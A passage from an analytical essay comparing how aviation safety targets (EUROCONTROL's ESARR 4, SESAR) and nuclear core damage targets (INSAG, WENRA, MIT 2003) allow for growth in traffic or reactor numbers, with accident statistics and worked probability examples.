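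The mid-air figure is based on only three events. EUROCONTROL estimated that even with five events, the true rate could plausibly be 0.4 to 2 times the calculated value. The analysts assumed that crashes into terrain were falling by 8% a year, but this trend was not statistically significant. They recommended quoting the final targets to one significant figure, or two at most.

The exercise also shows why 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ is hard to compare with other aviation targets. ICAO's combined limit for en-route collisions is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour. The navigation example gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for en-route collisions from all causes, which is about nine times stricter. A project could easily meet ICAO's target and still miss the European one. EUROCONTROL proposed a new method partly because it found many gaps and inconsistencies among existing targets. It had already objected that ICAO's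 figures often relied on worldwide records and undocumented assumptions.

Another source of confusion is how to count safety nets, the automatic warnings that give a last chance to avoid a collision. Some alert the controller, and others tell the pilots to climb or descend. Accident records from the 1990s already include the benefit of the safety nets then in use, so a provider that must meet a limit based on those records without counting safety nets faces a stricter test than the records alone would justify. But a provider that counts them may come to depend on a backup and let the normal separation of aircraft get worse. ESARR 4 left national regulators to decide whether providers could count them.

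### Should every target fall equally?

In the navigation example, the target for every kind of accident falls by the same 45%. EUROCONTROL itself called this "very unlikely to be the optimal approach", because it does not account for what causes the accidents or what it would cost to prevent them.

Its own figures for landings show the problem. In a precision approach, equipment on the ground gives pilots a glide path to follow down to the runway. Non-precision approaches lack this vertical guidance. They made up only about 8% of approaches but accounted for 16 of the 19 fatal crashes into terrain on final approach and 17 of the 20 fatal landing accidents. Counting both kinds of accident, EUROCONTROL estimated a rate for 2004 of about 1.3 fatal accidents per million non-precision approaches, and about one sixtieth of that for precision approaches.

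Under an equal cut, airports with precision equipment would have to reduce a risk that was already very small. Installing the equipment at other airports might do more good. At EUROCONTROL's rates, reducing the share of non-precision approaches from 8.3% to about 3.8% would lower the combined risk by 45%, even if neither type of approach became safer. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because airports without the equipment may also have more difficult terrain or worse weather, which a glide path does not change.

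The criticism applies to this way of dividing the reduction, not to the no-increase objective, which concerns only the total. EUROCONTROL allowed providers to divide the ESARR 4 limit by phase of flight, type of accident or ATM function if they could justify the division to their regulator. An equal cut needs no information about causes, so it is convenient when nobody yet has a good model of how accidents happen. EUROCONTROL hoped to replace the equal cut with a model of future risks, but the model it needed for 2012 was not ready.

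### Why SESAR asked for more

In 2007 SESAR, Europe's programme to modernise ATM, published much more ambitious goals, which Brooker (2008) lists in *SESAR's ATM Target Concept*. By 2020 the system should handle 73% more traffic than in 2005 and be three times safer, with half the ATM cost per flight and 10% less environmental impact. In the longer term, it should handle three times the traffic and be ten times safer.

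Under the reasoning behind ESARR 4, 73% more traffic would require the accident rate per flight to fall by a factor of 1.73. SESAR's planners asked for a factor of three because they assumed that safety had to improve with the square of traffic, and the square of 1.73 is 2.99. For a threefold increase in traffic, the same rule gives a factor of 9, which they rounded up to 10.

The square comes from counting pairs of aircraft, since a collision involves two. N aircraft in the same airspace form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If each pair is as likely to collide as before, total collisions rise with the square of traffic. The risk on each flight also rises, because there are more aircraft it could collide with.

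This appears to conflict with dividing by N, but the two calculations answer different questions. Suppose traffic is multiplied by g:

| | g = 1.73 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total collisions if nothing improves (g²) | 2.99 times as many | 9 times as many |
| Risk per flight if nothing improves (g) | 1.73 times as high | 3 times as high |
| Risk per flight that keeps the total level (1/g) | 0.58 of the original | 0.33 of the original |
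| Improvement needed over unchanged practice (g²) | 2.99 times | 9 times |

As traffic grows, the limit on risk per flight still has to fall only in proportion, as in ESARR 4. But crowding also raises the risk per flight, so the system's ability to prevent each possible collision has to improve with the square of traffic.

The effect on the total therefore depends on what "three times safer" means. If it means that each pair of aircraft is three times less likely to collide, the total stays level by 2020. If it means that the accident rate per flight falls to a third, the total falls by about 42%, because 1.73 divided by 3 is 0.58. For the longer-term goal, the second meaning would cut the total by 70%. Only the first meaning fits the no-increase objective.

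The square is also an approximation, because it assumes that extra flights use the same airspace at the same times as existing ones. Flights on new routes or at quieter hours would add fewer close encounters. But controllers near the limit of their capacity might make more mistakes per pair of aircraft, and collisions would then rise faster than the square of traffic.

Some accidents involve only one aircraft. In the navigation example, crashes into terrain and landing accidents make up about a fifth of ATM's total contribution, and there is no obvious reason for these to grow faster than traffic. If that fifth grows in proportion to traffic and the rest grows with the square of traffic, safety would need to improve by a factor of about 2.7 for the 2020 goal and a little under 8 for the long-term one. SESAR's round figures were somewhat stricter, but the difference was small compared with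 the uncertainty in any traffic forecast.

### Could the new system be three times safer?

SESAR derived its factor of three from traffic forecasts, not from an assessment of how to achieve it. Brooker examined the programme's proposed method. In a sample of 117 British near-miss reports, he attributed about nine in ten to a mistake or misjudgement by a controller or pilot. Equipment failures played almost no part. A much safer system would therefore have to prevent misunderstandings between people, or catch them before aircraft came close.

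SESAR planned to do this by giving each flight a precise path in space and time, which computers on the ground and in the aircraft would share. Pilots and controllers would then have the same information about each aircraft's planned route. Any clear deviation from the path would be a warning sign, and software could detect a conflict early enough for people to resolve it calmly. The same technology was supposed to increase capacity, since a controller who spends less time on the radio can handle more aircraft.

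Brooker found the idea plausible but thought the evidence for it was thin. An earlier European research project, PHARE, had spent about €90 million over ten years on similar technology. The equipment worked, but the project did not show that controllers could handle more traffic with it, possibly because they had too little training or did not trust the new tools. Less than two of the 162 pages in SESAR's plan covered how people would work with automation. Brooker also thought each stage of the transition would be harder to prove safe than the finished system, because aircraft with and without the new equipment would have to share airspace for part of the transition.

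These doubts don't affect the arithmetic. If traffic grows by 73% and the system fails to improve by roughly a factor of three, accidents will rise. A regulator committed to the no-increase objective would then have to limit traffic until the system had improved enough, and ESARR 4's guidance mentions restricting capacity as a possible safety measure.

### A later scheme with slower growth

Air navigation providers kept building growth into their targets after the forecasts changed. *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment*, a presentation of a joint risk scheme for several providers, starts from worldwide accidents in 2000–2009 and allows for traffic to grow by a factor of 1.16 between 2007 and 2018.

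The scheme also sets limits for less serious events, which ESARR 4 had left blank. The providers allow serious incidents (class 2) to be 1,000 times as frequent as accidents, major incidents (class 3) 10,000 times and significant incidents (class 4) a million times. If the same ratios applied to the ESARR 4 limit, a provider could have one serious incident in about 65,000 flight hours. Even the small state with 500,000 flight hours a year could check its own records against that limit, which would allow about eight serious incidents a year.

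A growth factor of 1.16 over 11 years is about 1.4% a year. To keep the number of accidents level, these providers had to cut their target rates by only 14%. At the 5.3% a year in the navigation example, the cut over 11 years would be 43%.

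## Has the number of air accidents stayed level as traffic grew?

The number of fatal airline accidents fell by well over half between 1970 and 2019, while the number of flights roughly quadrupled. Departures worldwide rose from 9.4 million to 39.2 million, according to IndexMundi's *World – Air transport*, which reproduces ICAO's figures. Using the Aviation Safety Network, a public accident database, Javier (2020) found in *Aviation safety evolution (2019 update)* that the rate fell from 6.35 to 0.51 fatal accidents per million flights over the same period. Multiplying flights by rate gives about 60 fatal accidents in 1970 and 20 in 2019. At the 1970 rate, there would have been about 250 in 2019.

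Deaths have fallen too, as this table of selected years shows.

| Year | Flights (millions) | Fatal accidents | Deaths on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | about 9.6 | 75 | 2,389 |
| 1985 | 11.2 (Western-built jets only) | 41 | 2,230 |
| 2024 | 37.9 | 15 | 268 |
| 2025 | 38.7 | 12 | 420 |

The 1972 accident figures come from the Aviation Safety Network's database, as quoted in SlashGear's *Why 1972 Was The Worst Year In Aviation Safety*. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the same database, through Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). The 1985 figures come from Learmount's *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* (2026). He calls 1985 the worst year ever for deaths, so his count must cover different flights from the database's.

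In 1962 Lundberg thought that holding passenger deaths at 400 a year was desirable but unattainable. By Learmount's count, deaths averaged 276 a year over the most recent decade, including crew. Boeing's projection of a crash almost every week by 2015, which the Gore commission quoted in 1997, also proved far too high. For 2015, the 2016 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* lists 15 large jets destroyed or written off and three fatal accidents, though it excludes deliberate acts such as that year's Germanwings crash.

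### Five counts of one year

Anyone comparing totals has to check what each organisation counts. The number of fatal accidents in 2025 ranges from 3 to 12:

| Who counted | Fatal accidents | Deaths | Main limits of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 3 | 67 on board, 16 others | Western-built jets above 27 tonnes; omits Air India 171 |
| ICAO | 4 | 387 | Scheduled flights, aeroplanes above 5.7 tonnes |
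| IATA | 8 | 394 on board | Commercial flights |
| Learmount | 11 | 420 on board | Airline flights |
| Flight Safety Foundation | 12 | 420 on board, 33 others | Any model that can carry more than 14 passengers |

Airways reported the figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. The largest gap in the death counts comes from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, which killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) both leave it out because investigators had not yet assigned a cause.

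### When and where the total fell

Boeing's totals allow a comparison over longer periods. The first row below comes from subtracting the 2006–2015 figures from those for 1959–2015.

| Period | Departures per year (millions) | Fatal accidents per year | Deaths on board per year | Fatal accidents per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2005 | 10 | 11.8 | 563 | 1.14 |
| 2006–2015 | 23 | 6.5 | 319 | 0.29 |
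| 2016–2025 | about 28 | 3.1 | 112 | 0.11 |

Adding the Air India crash would raise the last row to 3.2 accidents and 136 deaths a year. Boeing finds that departures grew by 22% between the last two periods, while the fatal accident rate fell by 60%. An 18% fall in the rate would have kept the number of fatal accidents level.

The number of accidents that killed passengers seems to have stayed within a broad band for decades while traffic grew. Paul Hayes of the data company Cirium counted 20 to 30 such accidents in a typical year in earlier decades, then an average of 14.7 a year in the 2000s, 8.6 in the 2010s and 3.6 in the five years to 2024. Most of the fall in this count is therefore fairly recent.

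The United States had a similar plateau. American airlines had 17 fatal accidents in 1960 and 8 in 1970, according to *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. They averaged about four a year in 1990–97 and 2.4 in 1998–2005, when they were flying about three times the total distance they flew in 1970.

Some recent totals have risen. ICAO counted 66 accidents of all kinds and 72 deaths in 2023, then 95 accidents and 296 deaths in 2024 (ICAO (2025)). In 2025 accidents fell to 85, but deaths rose again to 387, including 260 from the Air India crash (ICAO). Outside the airlines, Flight Safety Foundation counted 13 fatal accidents to corporate jets in 2025, compared with an average of 7.4 a year over the previous five years.

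According to Boeing, fatal accidents per million departures fell between 1996–2005 and 2016–2025 from 0.69 to 0.08 for airlines based in Asia and the Pacific, from 0.41 to 0.11 for those in Europe and the North Atlantic, and from 0.30 to 0.09 for those in North and Central America. In South America and the Middle East, the rate fell from about 2 to just above 0.2. The number of fatal accidents almost certainly fell in all these regions too, because world jet traffic grew only about 2.2-fold between 1995 and 2025. Flights would have had to more than triple in North and Central America, and grow almost ninefold in Asia and the Pacific, for the number to have risen there.

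### Barnett's measure of a passenger's risk

Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has spent decades estimating the chance that a passenger dies on a flight. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), he and Alexander Wang calculated this risk for a passenger who picks a flight at random. They added up the fraction of passengers killed on each flight and divided the total by the number of flights. A flight that kills everyone counts as 1, and one that kills a fifth of its passengers counts as 0.2. The big American airlines made 44.7 million flights in 1987–96 and had 15 accidents that killed passengers. The fractions for these accidents added up to 6.63, which gives a risk of about 1 in 6.5 million.

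Barnett's later studies use a simpler measure, the number of passengers killed divided by the number who boarded. He and Wang had criticised this measure in 2000, because a crash with 150 people on board counts three times as much as the same crash with 50. Barnett now considers it the most defensible statistic, since it answers the question a person holding a boarding pass would ask. His 2024 paper with Jan Reig Torra, *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the results:

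| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The last period covers only five years, so its smaller improvement does not mean that progress slowed. Overall, the risk has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. At that pace, deaths would stay level only if boardings doubled every decade.

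Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three tiers by safety record. The first includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, and the second includes Brazil, India, South Korea and Turkey. In both, the risk in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. In the third tier, the rest of the world, it was 36.5 times as high as in the first, or roughly 1 in 2.2 million. The risk in these countries also halved, but it is still a little worse than the world average for 1998–2007, which puts them about two decades behind.

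The figures for the safest countries depend heavily on single events. The first two tiers had 153 passenger deaths in the five years, 123 of them in one China Eastern crash in 2022. Without that crash, their combined risk would have been about a fifth of the published figure.

### Accidents involving European air traffic management

Europe had two major collisions soon after EUROCONTROL published its limit in April 2001. In October 2001 a Cessna business jet and an SAS airliner collided on the runway at Milan's Linate airport, killing 118 people. In July 2002 a DHL cargo jet and a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71. The passenger jet's crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend despite an automatic onboard warning to climb.

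The investigations found weaknesses in how the organisations managed safety. Linate had no safety management system, FlightGlobal reported, and Skyguide, the Swiss provider handling the aircraft at Überlingen, was running its own system piecemeal. EUROCONTROL responded with a safety action plan. AIN's *Eurocontrol Study Says European ATC Safer* (2006) describes a later EUROCONTROL-commissioned survey that found all 42 states had "considerably strengthened" their frameworks.

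From 2011 to 2014, commercial aeroplanes above 2.25 tonnes in the EUROCONTROL area had no fatal accidents related to air navigation services, and one non-fatal accident to which those services contributed (Flight Safety Foundation). Boeing's more recent figures cover only jets and do not record whether air traffic management was a cause. They include eight fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 involving operators based in Europe and the North Atlantic. None was a mid-air collision, and one was a runway incursion (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway by mistake).

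### Why a decade without accidents proves little

This record looks good, but it is hard to tell whether European ATM meets its limit of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. If the airspace handled 20 million flight hours a year (a round figure for illustration), a system exactly at the limit would average 0.31 accidents a year, or about one every three years. It would still have about a 13% chance of at least two accidents in a given two-year period, as happened in 2001 and 2002.

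An analyst can use the rule of three to show that a system meets the limit. If the true rate is r accidents per flight hour, the chance of no accidents in n hours is exp(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n hours without an accident, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. At 20 million flight hours a year, meeting the limit this way would take at least ten accident-free years, because 3 divided by 200 million hours is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, just under the limit.

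Even a system that meets the limit will probably fail this test:

| True accident rate | Chance of no accident in one year | Chance of no accident in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the limit | 54% | 0.2% |
| At the limit | 73% | 4.5% |
| Half the limit | 86% | 21% |
| One tenth of the limit | 97% | 73% |

A system with twice the permitted accident rate has a better than even chance of getting through any given year without an accident. A system with half the permitted rate has only about a one in five chance of going ten years without one. If a single accident happens, the analyst needs about 15 years of traffic instead of ten to be equally confident that the system meets the limit.

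If the accident-rate limit tightens as traffic grows, growth does not lengthen the time needed to test whether the limit is met. The no-increase objective permits a constant number of accidents per year, A, so an accident-free period of 3/A years is always enough. Confirming the stricter rate takes more flight hours, but busier airspace accumulates them in the same time. However, equipment, procedures and staff can change over a decade, so the result describes an average of several systems.

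A record with no fatal accidents is even weaker evidence of safety in regions with few flights. Airlines based in Western and Central Africa had no fatal jet accidents in Boeing's count for 2016–2025, but they made only about half a million departures. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of about 6 fatal accidents per million departures, which is more than 50 times Europe's measured rate. Their rate for accidents of all kinds was 19 times Europe's.

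### Incidents as a substitute

Because accidents are so rare, ATM organisations also count incidents. TravelDailyNews reported figures for the airspace block shared by six countries in central and western Europe, including France and Germany. Cases in which ATM contributed to aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow fell from 1,023 in 2015 to 970 in 2016. Runway incursions with an ATM contribution fell from 143 to 116. Incidents are frequent enough to show a change much sooner than accidents can, though a drop of 53 from about 1,000 is only slightly more than chance would typically produce.

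Fewer incidents may not mean fewer deaths. Barnett and Wang found that among major American airlines, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds. When they compared individual airlines in 1990–96, those with more incidents had a slightly lower risk of death (a correlation of −0.10). The negative correlation was a little stronger for serious non-fatal accidents (−0.34). With so few airlines, both correlations could be due to chance, but nothing in the data suggests that incident rates predict deaths. One possible reason is that careful airlines report more incidents.

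Category names can also mislead. Flight Safety Foundation lists four accidents related to mid-air collisions in 2025, more than in the previous five years combined. Two of them involved no collision, but cabin crew suffered serious injuries when their aircraft manoeuvred in response to a collision warning. A third was a collision with a weather balloon.

Incidents are still useful for finding hazards. The fourth of those accidents, the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter near Washington, killed 67 people. Flight Safety Foundation blames it partly on a failure to act on warning signals, and wants the industry to stop dismissing repeated close encounters. Barnett and Wang likewise thought safety staff should study every incident, even though incident totals are a poor measure of risk.

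### What made flying safer?

Airbus credits regulation, safety culture and training as well as technology, and it compares generations of jets to show the effect of technology. The third generation, from 1980, brought electronic displays, better navigation and systems that warn pilots about terrain ahead. Crews flew working aircraft into the ground at a rate 87% lower than in the second generation. The fourth, from 1988, added fly-by-wire controls, in which computers keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle. Fatal accidents from loss of control were 91% less frequent than in the third generation. Over the past ten years, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets had 0.04.

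These comparisons probably overstate how much newer aircraft improved safety. Second-generation jets did much of their flying in the 1970s and 1980s, when training and air traffic control were also worse. Richer airlines with better training may also be the ones that buy newer aircraft. Airbus has an interest in the result, since its jets made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The 787 that crashed at Ahmedabad is also a fourth-generation jet. Counting that crash would add about 0.05 per million flights to the generation's 2025 rate, which is more than its ten-year average.

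Training also changed in the 1980s, when airlines adopted crew resource management, which teaches crews to communicate and share decisions. Learmount mentions more reliable engines and cockpit displays that are easier to understand. Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of American regulators and accident investigators all contributed. None of these sources shows how much each factor contributed.

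Accident investigations should spread lessons from one airline to the rest, as they did after Linate and Überlingen, but much of that potential goes unused. Investigators have released final reports for only about 41% of the fatal airliner accidents in 2020–2024.

### Did numerical targets help?

The best case for targets comes from the United States. Barnett and Wang found no clear change in the safety of American jet airlines between 1977–86 and 1987–96. A goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% was set in 1997. Barnett (2019) calculates that the risk of death per flight on American airlines fell by 95%, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15.

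The starting period includes the two big crashes of 1996, which makes the fall look larger. But the drop is still 88% when measured from Barnett and Wang's figure of 1 in 6.5 million for 1987–96, which covers only the largest airlines. The timing therefore fits the idea that the goal helped, perhaps by getting airlines and government to agree on which causes to fix first, though it doesn't show that they needed a numerical target to agree.

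The evidence is weaker elsewhere. World risk halved between 1968–77 and 1978–87, long before either the American goal or the European limit, and it fell no faster in 1998–2007. The European improvements that AIN describes followed two disasters and concerned how organisations managed safety. *Future Challenges to Safety* (2020), from Eurocontrol's Performance Review Commission, attributes the progress in air traffic management to better equipment, more efficient operations and additional safety defences, and does not mention numerical limits. Targets may have influenced which equipment providers bought, but these records are not enough to separate that effect from everything else that was changing. On this evidence, numerical targets were probably a secondary cause at most.

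### Airbus's warning

In early 2017 Airbus warned that accidents could soon become more frequent. In the company's *Safety, Our Shared Destination*, Yannick Vanhecke noted that fourth-generation jets had about one fatal accident per 10 million flights, a rate that had barely fallen in ten years. Forecasters expected traffic to double within 15 years, so if the rate stayed flat, the number of accidents would double too.

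So far this has not happened. The fourth-generation rate has since fallen to about one in 25 million flights, excluding the Air India crash. Jet flights also grew by only 15% between 2015 and 2025, partly because of the pandemic. The forecast was for passenger-kilometres, which can grow faster than flights when aircraft become larger or fuller, or fly further.

The warning may apply better to the coming decades. Airbus now expects passenger traffic to grow by about 3.6% a year, which would double it in 20 years. In 2025, fourth-generation aircraft made 59% of jet flights and third-generation aircraft made 41%. At each generation's ten-year fatal accident rate, this mix gives about 0.08 fatal accidents per million flights. Replacing every third-generation jet with a fourth-generation one would lower that to 0.04, if the difference in rates is due to the aircraft. That would be just enough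 to offset one doubling of flights, and keeping the number of accidents level beyond that would require other safety improvements.

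## Why were new reactors given a core damage target ten times stricter?

In 1988 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of senior experts that advises the head of the IAEA, proposed two limits on core damage frequency (CDF). Existing plants should stay below about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and future plants should reach 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter. INSAG explained the factor of ten as something good engineering should deliver, whereas EUROCONTROL later set its air traffic limit by dividing by a traffic forecast. Others argued that more reactors would need stricter targets, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out the fullest version of that argument in 2003.

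### What INSAG asked for

INSAG was preparing its safety principles when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and the accident made the group speed up. Its report, INSAG-3, contains fifty specific principles, from choosing a site to preparing for emergencies. INSAG reviewed the targets again in INSAG-5, a 1992 report for the IAEA. It expected a future plant that followed all the principles to be ten times safer than existing plants. It applied the same factor to accidents that would require prompt action outside the plant, such as evacuation, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year at existing plants and 1 in 1,000,000 at future ones.

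INSAG-5 also mentions a larger number of reactors, but only to put the target "in ordinary terms". With 1,000 plants of the future type, more than twice as many as existed in 1992, the world would have an accident like Three Mile Island once in 100 years on average, and one that required protecting people off the site once in 1,000 years. If INSAG had only wanted to keep the total number of accidents from rising, it could have asked for a two- to threefold cut in the risk per reactor. A tenfold cut is enough to offset a tenfold increase in the number of reactors.

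INSAG thought existing plants were already close to their own target. Water-cooled reactors had run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one severe accident, at Three Mile Island. (INSAG left Chernobyl out of this count because its reactor was of a different type.) One accident in that time is twice the target rate, but it is weak evidence that the plants were missing the target, because reactors that exactly met it would have had about a 39% chance of at least one accident.

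INSAG's targets are advice. The IAEA's *Safety principles for nuclear power plants* explains that INSAG-3 is not an IAEA safety standard because the agency published it without first asking its member states for comments. The response was mostly favourable, though some commenters doubted its value for countries with established nuclear programmes. INSAG kept both core damage figures when it revised the principles in the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), known as INSAG-12.

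According to *Whither Safety* (2009), a course text on reactor safety, most national regulators made the INSAG goal a minimum requirement. The NRC, however, kept its older goal for new American reactors.

Electricity companies also asked for 1 in 100,000. In the early 1990s the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for American utilities, included this figure in its requirements for new light-water reactors, the most common type. European utilities did the same in theirs. Such requirements have no legal force, but a manufacturer that ignores them may not find a buyer. Utilities have a financial reason to prevent core damage, which can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars even if nobody outside is hurt. In EUR (2020), an update of the European requirements, utilities also ask for dedicated equipment to limit the effects of a core melt.

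### Growth, evacuation and public confidence

In 1991 the IAEA's member states called for a small group of experts to develop safety principles for future reactors. The IAEA's *Development of safety principles for the design of future nuclear power plants* (1995) gives the group's three reasons for making new plants safer. First, industries tend to become safer as they learn from experience and research. Second, the experts wanted to keep the public's risk at its current low level even if the number of reactors increased greatly. Third, they wanted to make severe accidents less likely and less harmful, wherever a plant was built.

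Keeping the public's risk constant as the number of reactors grows is essentially the no-increase objective. But the experts did not forecast the number of reactors or calculate a target from its growth. They quoted INSAG's 1 in 100,000 as an example and left the decisions to national authorities.

They gave much more space to what happens outside the plant after an accident. They proposed that designers choose a set of severe accidents and ensure that none would require rapid evacuation or permanent relocation beyond the plant's immediate surroundings. Some countries already had similar limits. Sweden and Finland, for example, allowed no more than 0.1% of the fission products in a severely damaged core to escape.

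Limiting the harm from each accident also helps limit total harm as the number of reactors grows, since the total depends on both the number of accidents and their severity. It may do less for public confidence. Three Mile Island caused no radiation injuries among the public, yet it did lasting damage to the industry's reputation.

According to IEER, an American institute critical of nuclear power, the NRC has acknowledged that the public and investors will accept nuclear power only if the industry can show progress in safety. IEER also quotes NRC commissioner James Asselstine, who told Congress in 1986 to expect a core meltdown in the United States within 20 years at the current level of safety. With about 100 reactors, that is roughly 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, five times INSAG's limit for existing plants. No American power reactor has melted down since, but this does not prove Asselstine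 wrong, because even at that rate the chance of 20 years without a meltdown was about 37%.

According to GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, a book chapter, safety specialists had already calculated that the world's roughly 500 reactors would have one core melt every 40 years, which worried them. They used the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor per year. Many reactors had already been running for about 20 years. The same study estimated that only about one core melt in 100 would severely harm people's health, but the 40-year figure still persuaded specialists to plan for accidents worse than the ones plants had been designed to withstand.

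### The European objectives and the Vienna Declaration

Later international agreements dropped the numerical target. In November 2010 the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association set seven safety objectives for new plants (WENRA, 2010). One is to reduce core damage frequency as far as reasonably achievable. Another requires designers to "practically eliminate" core-melt accidents that would cause a large radioactive release, or an early one that leaves too little time to protect people. This means making such accidents physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. Under the same objective, any other core melt must not lead to permanent relocation, long-term limits on eating local food, or emergency evacuation beyond the plant's immediate vicinity.

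WENRA considered numerical targets and decided that they would be no more informative than its written objectives. It thought regulators would first need a standard way to calculate the figures, and that meeting a number might not be enough. Leaving out numbers avoids false precision, but it makes growth harder to allow for, because there is no obvious way to divide "as far as reasonably achievable" by the growth in reactor numbers, as a regulator could with a target of 1 in 100,000.

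WENRA cited lessons from operation and past accidents, new technology and better methods of assessing safety. France's nuclear regulator linked WENRA's work to renewed plans to build reactors around the world (ASN, 2010), but WENRA did not argue that each reactor must be safer because there will be more of them. WENRA's members committed to applying the objectives to any new reactor in Europe (ASN, *WENRA states its position on the safety goals for new nuclear reactors*, 2010). WENRA's statement is not a law, so it binds a plant's owner only through the decisions of a national regulator.

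After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed adding a stricter requirement for new plants to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The 77 parties could not agree to change the treaty's text, according to the German environment ministry's summary, *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety*. They instead adopted the principles in the IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) as political commitments, to guide them "as appropriate".

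Under the declaration, new plants should prevent accidents and, if one happens, avoid early releases and any release large enough to require long-term protective measures. The parties also agreed to look for safety improvements at existing plants and to report on their progress. Their stated reason was that nuclear accidents displace people and contaminate land. The declaration contains no CDF target and does not mention growth.

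| Document | CDF target for new reactors | Force | Main reasons | Role of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSAG-3 (1988) and INSAG-5 (1992) | 1 in 100,000 | Advice | Good engineering should achieve it | Illustrates the target |
| IAEA design principles (1995) | 1 in 100,000, as an example | Advice | Experience, growth, less harm off site | One of three reasons |
| WENRA objectives (2010) | As low as reasonably achievable | Commitment by regulators | Experience, better technology | Not given as a reason |
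| Vienna Declaration (2015) | None | Political commitment | Displaced people, contaminated land | None |

### The growth argument in numbers

Weinberg had argued before any of these documents appeared that growth called for stricter targets, using his example of a world with 10,000 breeder reactors and a meltdown every two years. INSAG's target for future plants, 1 in 100,000 a year, would not have satisfied him, because his 10,000 reactors would still average one meltdown every ten years. The rate he mentioned for breeders was one in a million, ten times stricter than INSAG's target.

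*The Future of Nuclear Power* (MIT, 2003) used a smaller and more plausible number of reactors. It examined a scenario in which the world's nuclear capacity grows from 360 gigawatts to 1,000 by mid-century, and it called for no increase in the frequency of serious accidents. It identified three kinds of damage from an accident: harm to people's health, the loss of an expensive plant, and a loss of public confidence that might shut other plants or stop construction.

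The group assumed that reactors would run for a total of 40,000 reactor-years between 2005 and 2055. It estimated the core damage frequency (CDF) of current technology at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which gives four core damage accidents over that period. The group thought there should be no more than one, so it asked for a CDF of 1 in 100,000. It considered this possible because manufacturers said that their new designs already achieved it, and it found their claims plausible.

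The total of 40,000 reactor-years implies an average of 800 reactors over the 50 years. The table below shows other growth paths from 400 reactors to 1,000 of about one gigawatt each.

| Path, 2005–2055 | Reactor-years | Accidents at 1 in 10,000 | Accidents at 1 in 100,000 | Rate that gives one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth (400 reactors) | 20,000 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Same percentage growth each year | 32,700 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 1 in 33,000 |
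| Same number added each year | 35,000 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 1 in 35,000 |
| MIT's total | 40,000 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1,000 reactors from the start | 50,000 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 1 in 50,000 |

MIT's total is somewhat high if the number of reactors grows steadily, but every growth path to 1,000 reactors gives between three and five accidents at the old accident rate.

The choice of one accident as the limit matters more. Even without growth, 400 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, would average two accidents in 50 years, so MIT's limit is twice as strict as the no-increase objective. The group described one accident as comparable with the safety of existing light-water reactors. It probably meant their record up to 2003, which included one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island. It did not explain why two would be too many, beyond citing the danger to health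 and public confidence.

By MIT's figures, a fourfold improvement would have been enough to cut the expected number of accidents from four to one. The tenfold improvement would cut it to 0.4, with a 33% chance of at least one accident in the 50 years.

But that assumes every reactor, old and new, meets the new target from 2005. If the 400 existing reactors instead stayed at 1 in 10,000 and retired at a steady pace over 40 years, they would run for 8,000 reactor-years and have 0.8 accidents on average. New reactors would supply the other 32,000 reactor-years and, at 1 in 100,000, have 0.32 accidents on average. The total is about 1.1, slightly above MIT's limit. So if only new reactors improve, a tenfold improvement is roughly what the limit requires, though the MIT group did not justify it this way.

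The meltdowns of three reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi in 2011 used up MIT's allowance of one accident. The reactors dated from the 1970s, so no target for new designs, however strict, could have prevented the meltdowns.

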